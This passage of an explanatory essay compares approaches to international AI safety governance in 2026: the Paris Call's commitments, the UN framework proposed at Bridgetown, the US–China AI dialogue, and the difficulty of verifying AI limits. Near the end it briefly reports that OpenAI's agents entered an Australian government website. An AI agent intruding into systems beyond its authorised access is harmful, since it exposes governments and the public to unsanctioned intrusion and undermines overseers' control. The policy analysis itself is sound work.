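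ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Paris Call's contents. Developers promise to:

- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and known risks
- help qualified independent experts to evaluate the models
- set up ways to interrupt a model's operation
- strengthen their internal oversight

Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. These rules would start to answer Mia Mottley's question about an agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in one public place. This could help developers judge whether a rival is holding back, which players in a stag hunt need to know.

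The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. Two weeks later, Macron offered a possible penalty when he told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles. Of all the ideas in the four proposals, this one comes closest to changing what developers gain from racing, because a company that expected to lose its European customers if it raced might no longer find racing profitable.

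As Macron described it, though, companies would only have to *agree* to the principles, and a racing developer could sign as easily as a restrained one. Governments would need to make access depend on conduct, such as passing an outside evaluation. France also can't close the European market by itself, because the EU sets most of the rules for that market, and dpa-AFX noted that no EU representative was listed as a participant in Macron's meeting. Excluding a company from the market would also do little about a model it never releases.

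António Guterres made the Bridgetown call on 23 November, five weeks before he was due to leave office. He asked states to develop a framework "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Speaking to reporters at the close, he more modestly asked states to begin discussions. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, sees the framework as a structure that each country can use to build its own safety institutions. Gill said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, as Head Topics reported.

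WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions comparable assessments, common terms, lessons from serious incidents and help for countries that want to test models locally. A country with no testing institute could benefit greatly from these. Guterres did not explain who would carry out oversight or what they could do if a developer refused to cooperate, so at the start of December the oversight part of the framework was only an aspiration.

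### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than their speeches about global governance suggest. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice on testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other directly of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

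Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader and vaguer, with Xi saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The military understanding would not cover the training or testing of commercial models in any case.

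Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to create "some" joint safety mechanisms, but gave no details in the remarks relayed by TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. On the same trip he repeated his opposition to global AI rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two positions are compatible if his objection is to a body in which other countries could outvote the United States, since a bilateral deal can only contain terms he accepts.

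The dialogue is also vulnerable to other disputes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes friction over American limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Those limits are part of the race because they are meant to slow China down. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would have little reason to restrain its developers while the United States was already trying to hold them back.

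### A universal body, a small club or a bilateral deal

| | Universal body | Small club | Bilateral deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 example | Framework proposed in Bridgetown | Paris Call for AI Security | US–China dialogue |
| Participation | Open to every state | Willing states and developers | Two states, home to nearly all frontier developers |
| Speed | About a year to develop a framework, if governments meet the target | A signed text at the end of one meeting | Two months from the September agreement to the Shenzhen understanding |
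| Verification | Oversight that nobody has yet defined | Outside experts, if developers cooperate | None announced |

Each arrangement can include serious verification if its members want it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 170 member states, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. In both cases governments had accepted specific limits, so inspectors knew what to look for, but no comparable limit exists for frontier AI.

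Inspectors would also find AI models harder to track than missiles, because someone can copy a model file in secret. Governments could watch the large data centres where companies train frontier models, but inspectors might need access to a company's commercial secrets to learn what it is training. The United States and China would each worry that the other was using inspections to steal technology. A small group of allies would find inspections easier, but it would exclude the rival its members most want to inspect.

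A universal body is slow mainly because so many governments have to agree, but it includes the countries that developers' agents might harm. If a US–China incident channel had existed in June 2026, American officials could have used it to warn Beijing about OpenAI's agents. Australia, whose government website an agent had entered, would not have been part of that channel. The Stubb–Støre call, which Prime Minister Albanese signed, would have governments share such reports more widely. Under a reporting rule, Australia would not have had to wait for an email from OpenAI, provided OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it.

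The practical choice depends on which restraint governments want. For incident reporting and agent containment, where developers lose little by cooperating, the Paris signatories could start without the United States or China and admit others later. A limit on the pace of development would need both of those governments, because if only one accepted it, that country's companies could fall behind the other's. It would also need verification that neither government has yet offered and that a UN vote could not impose on them.
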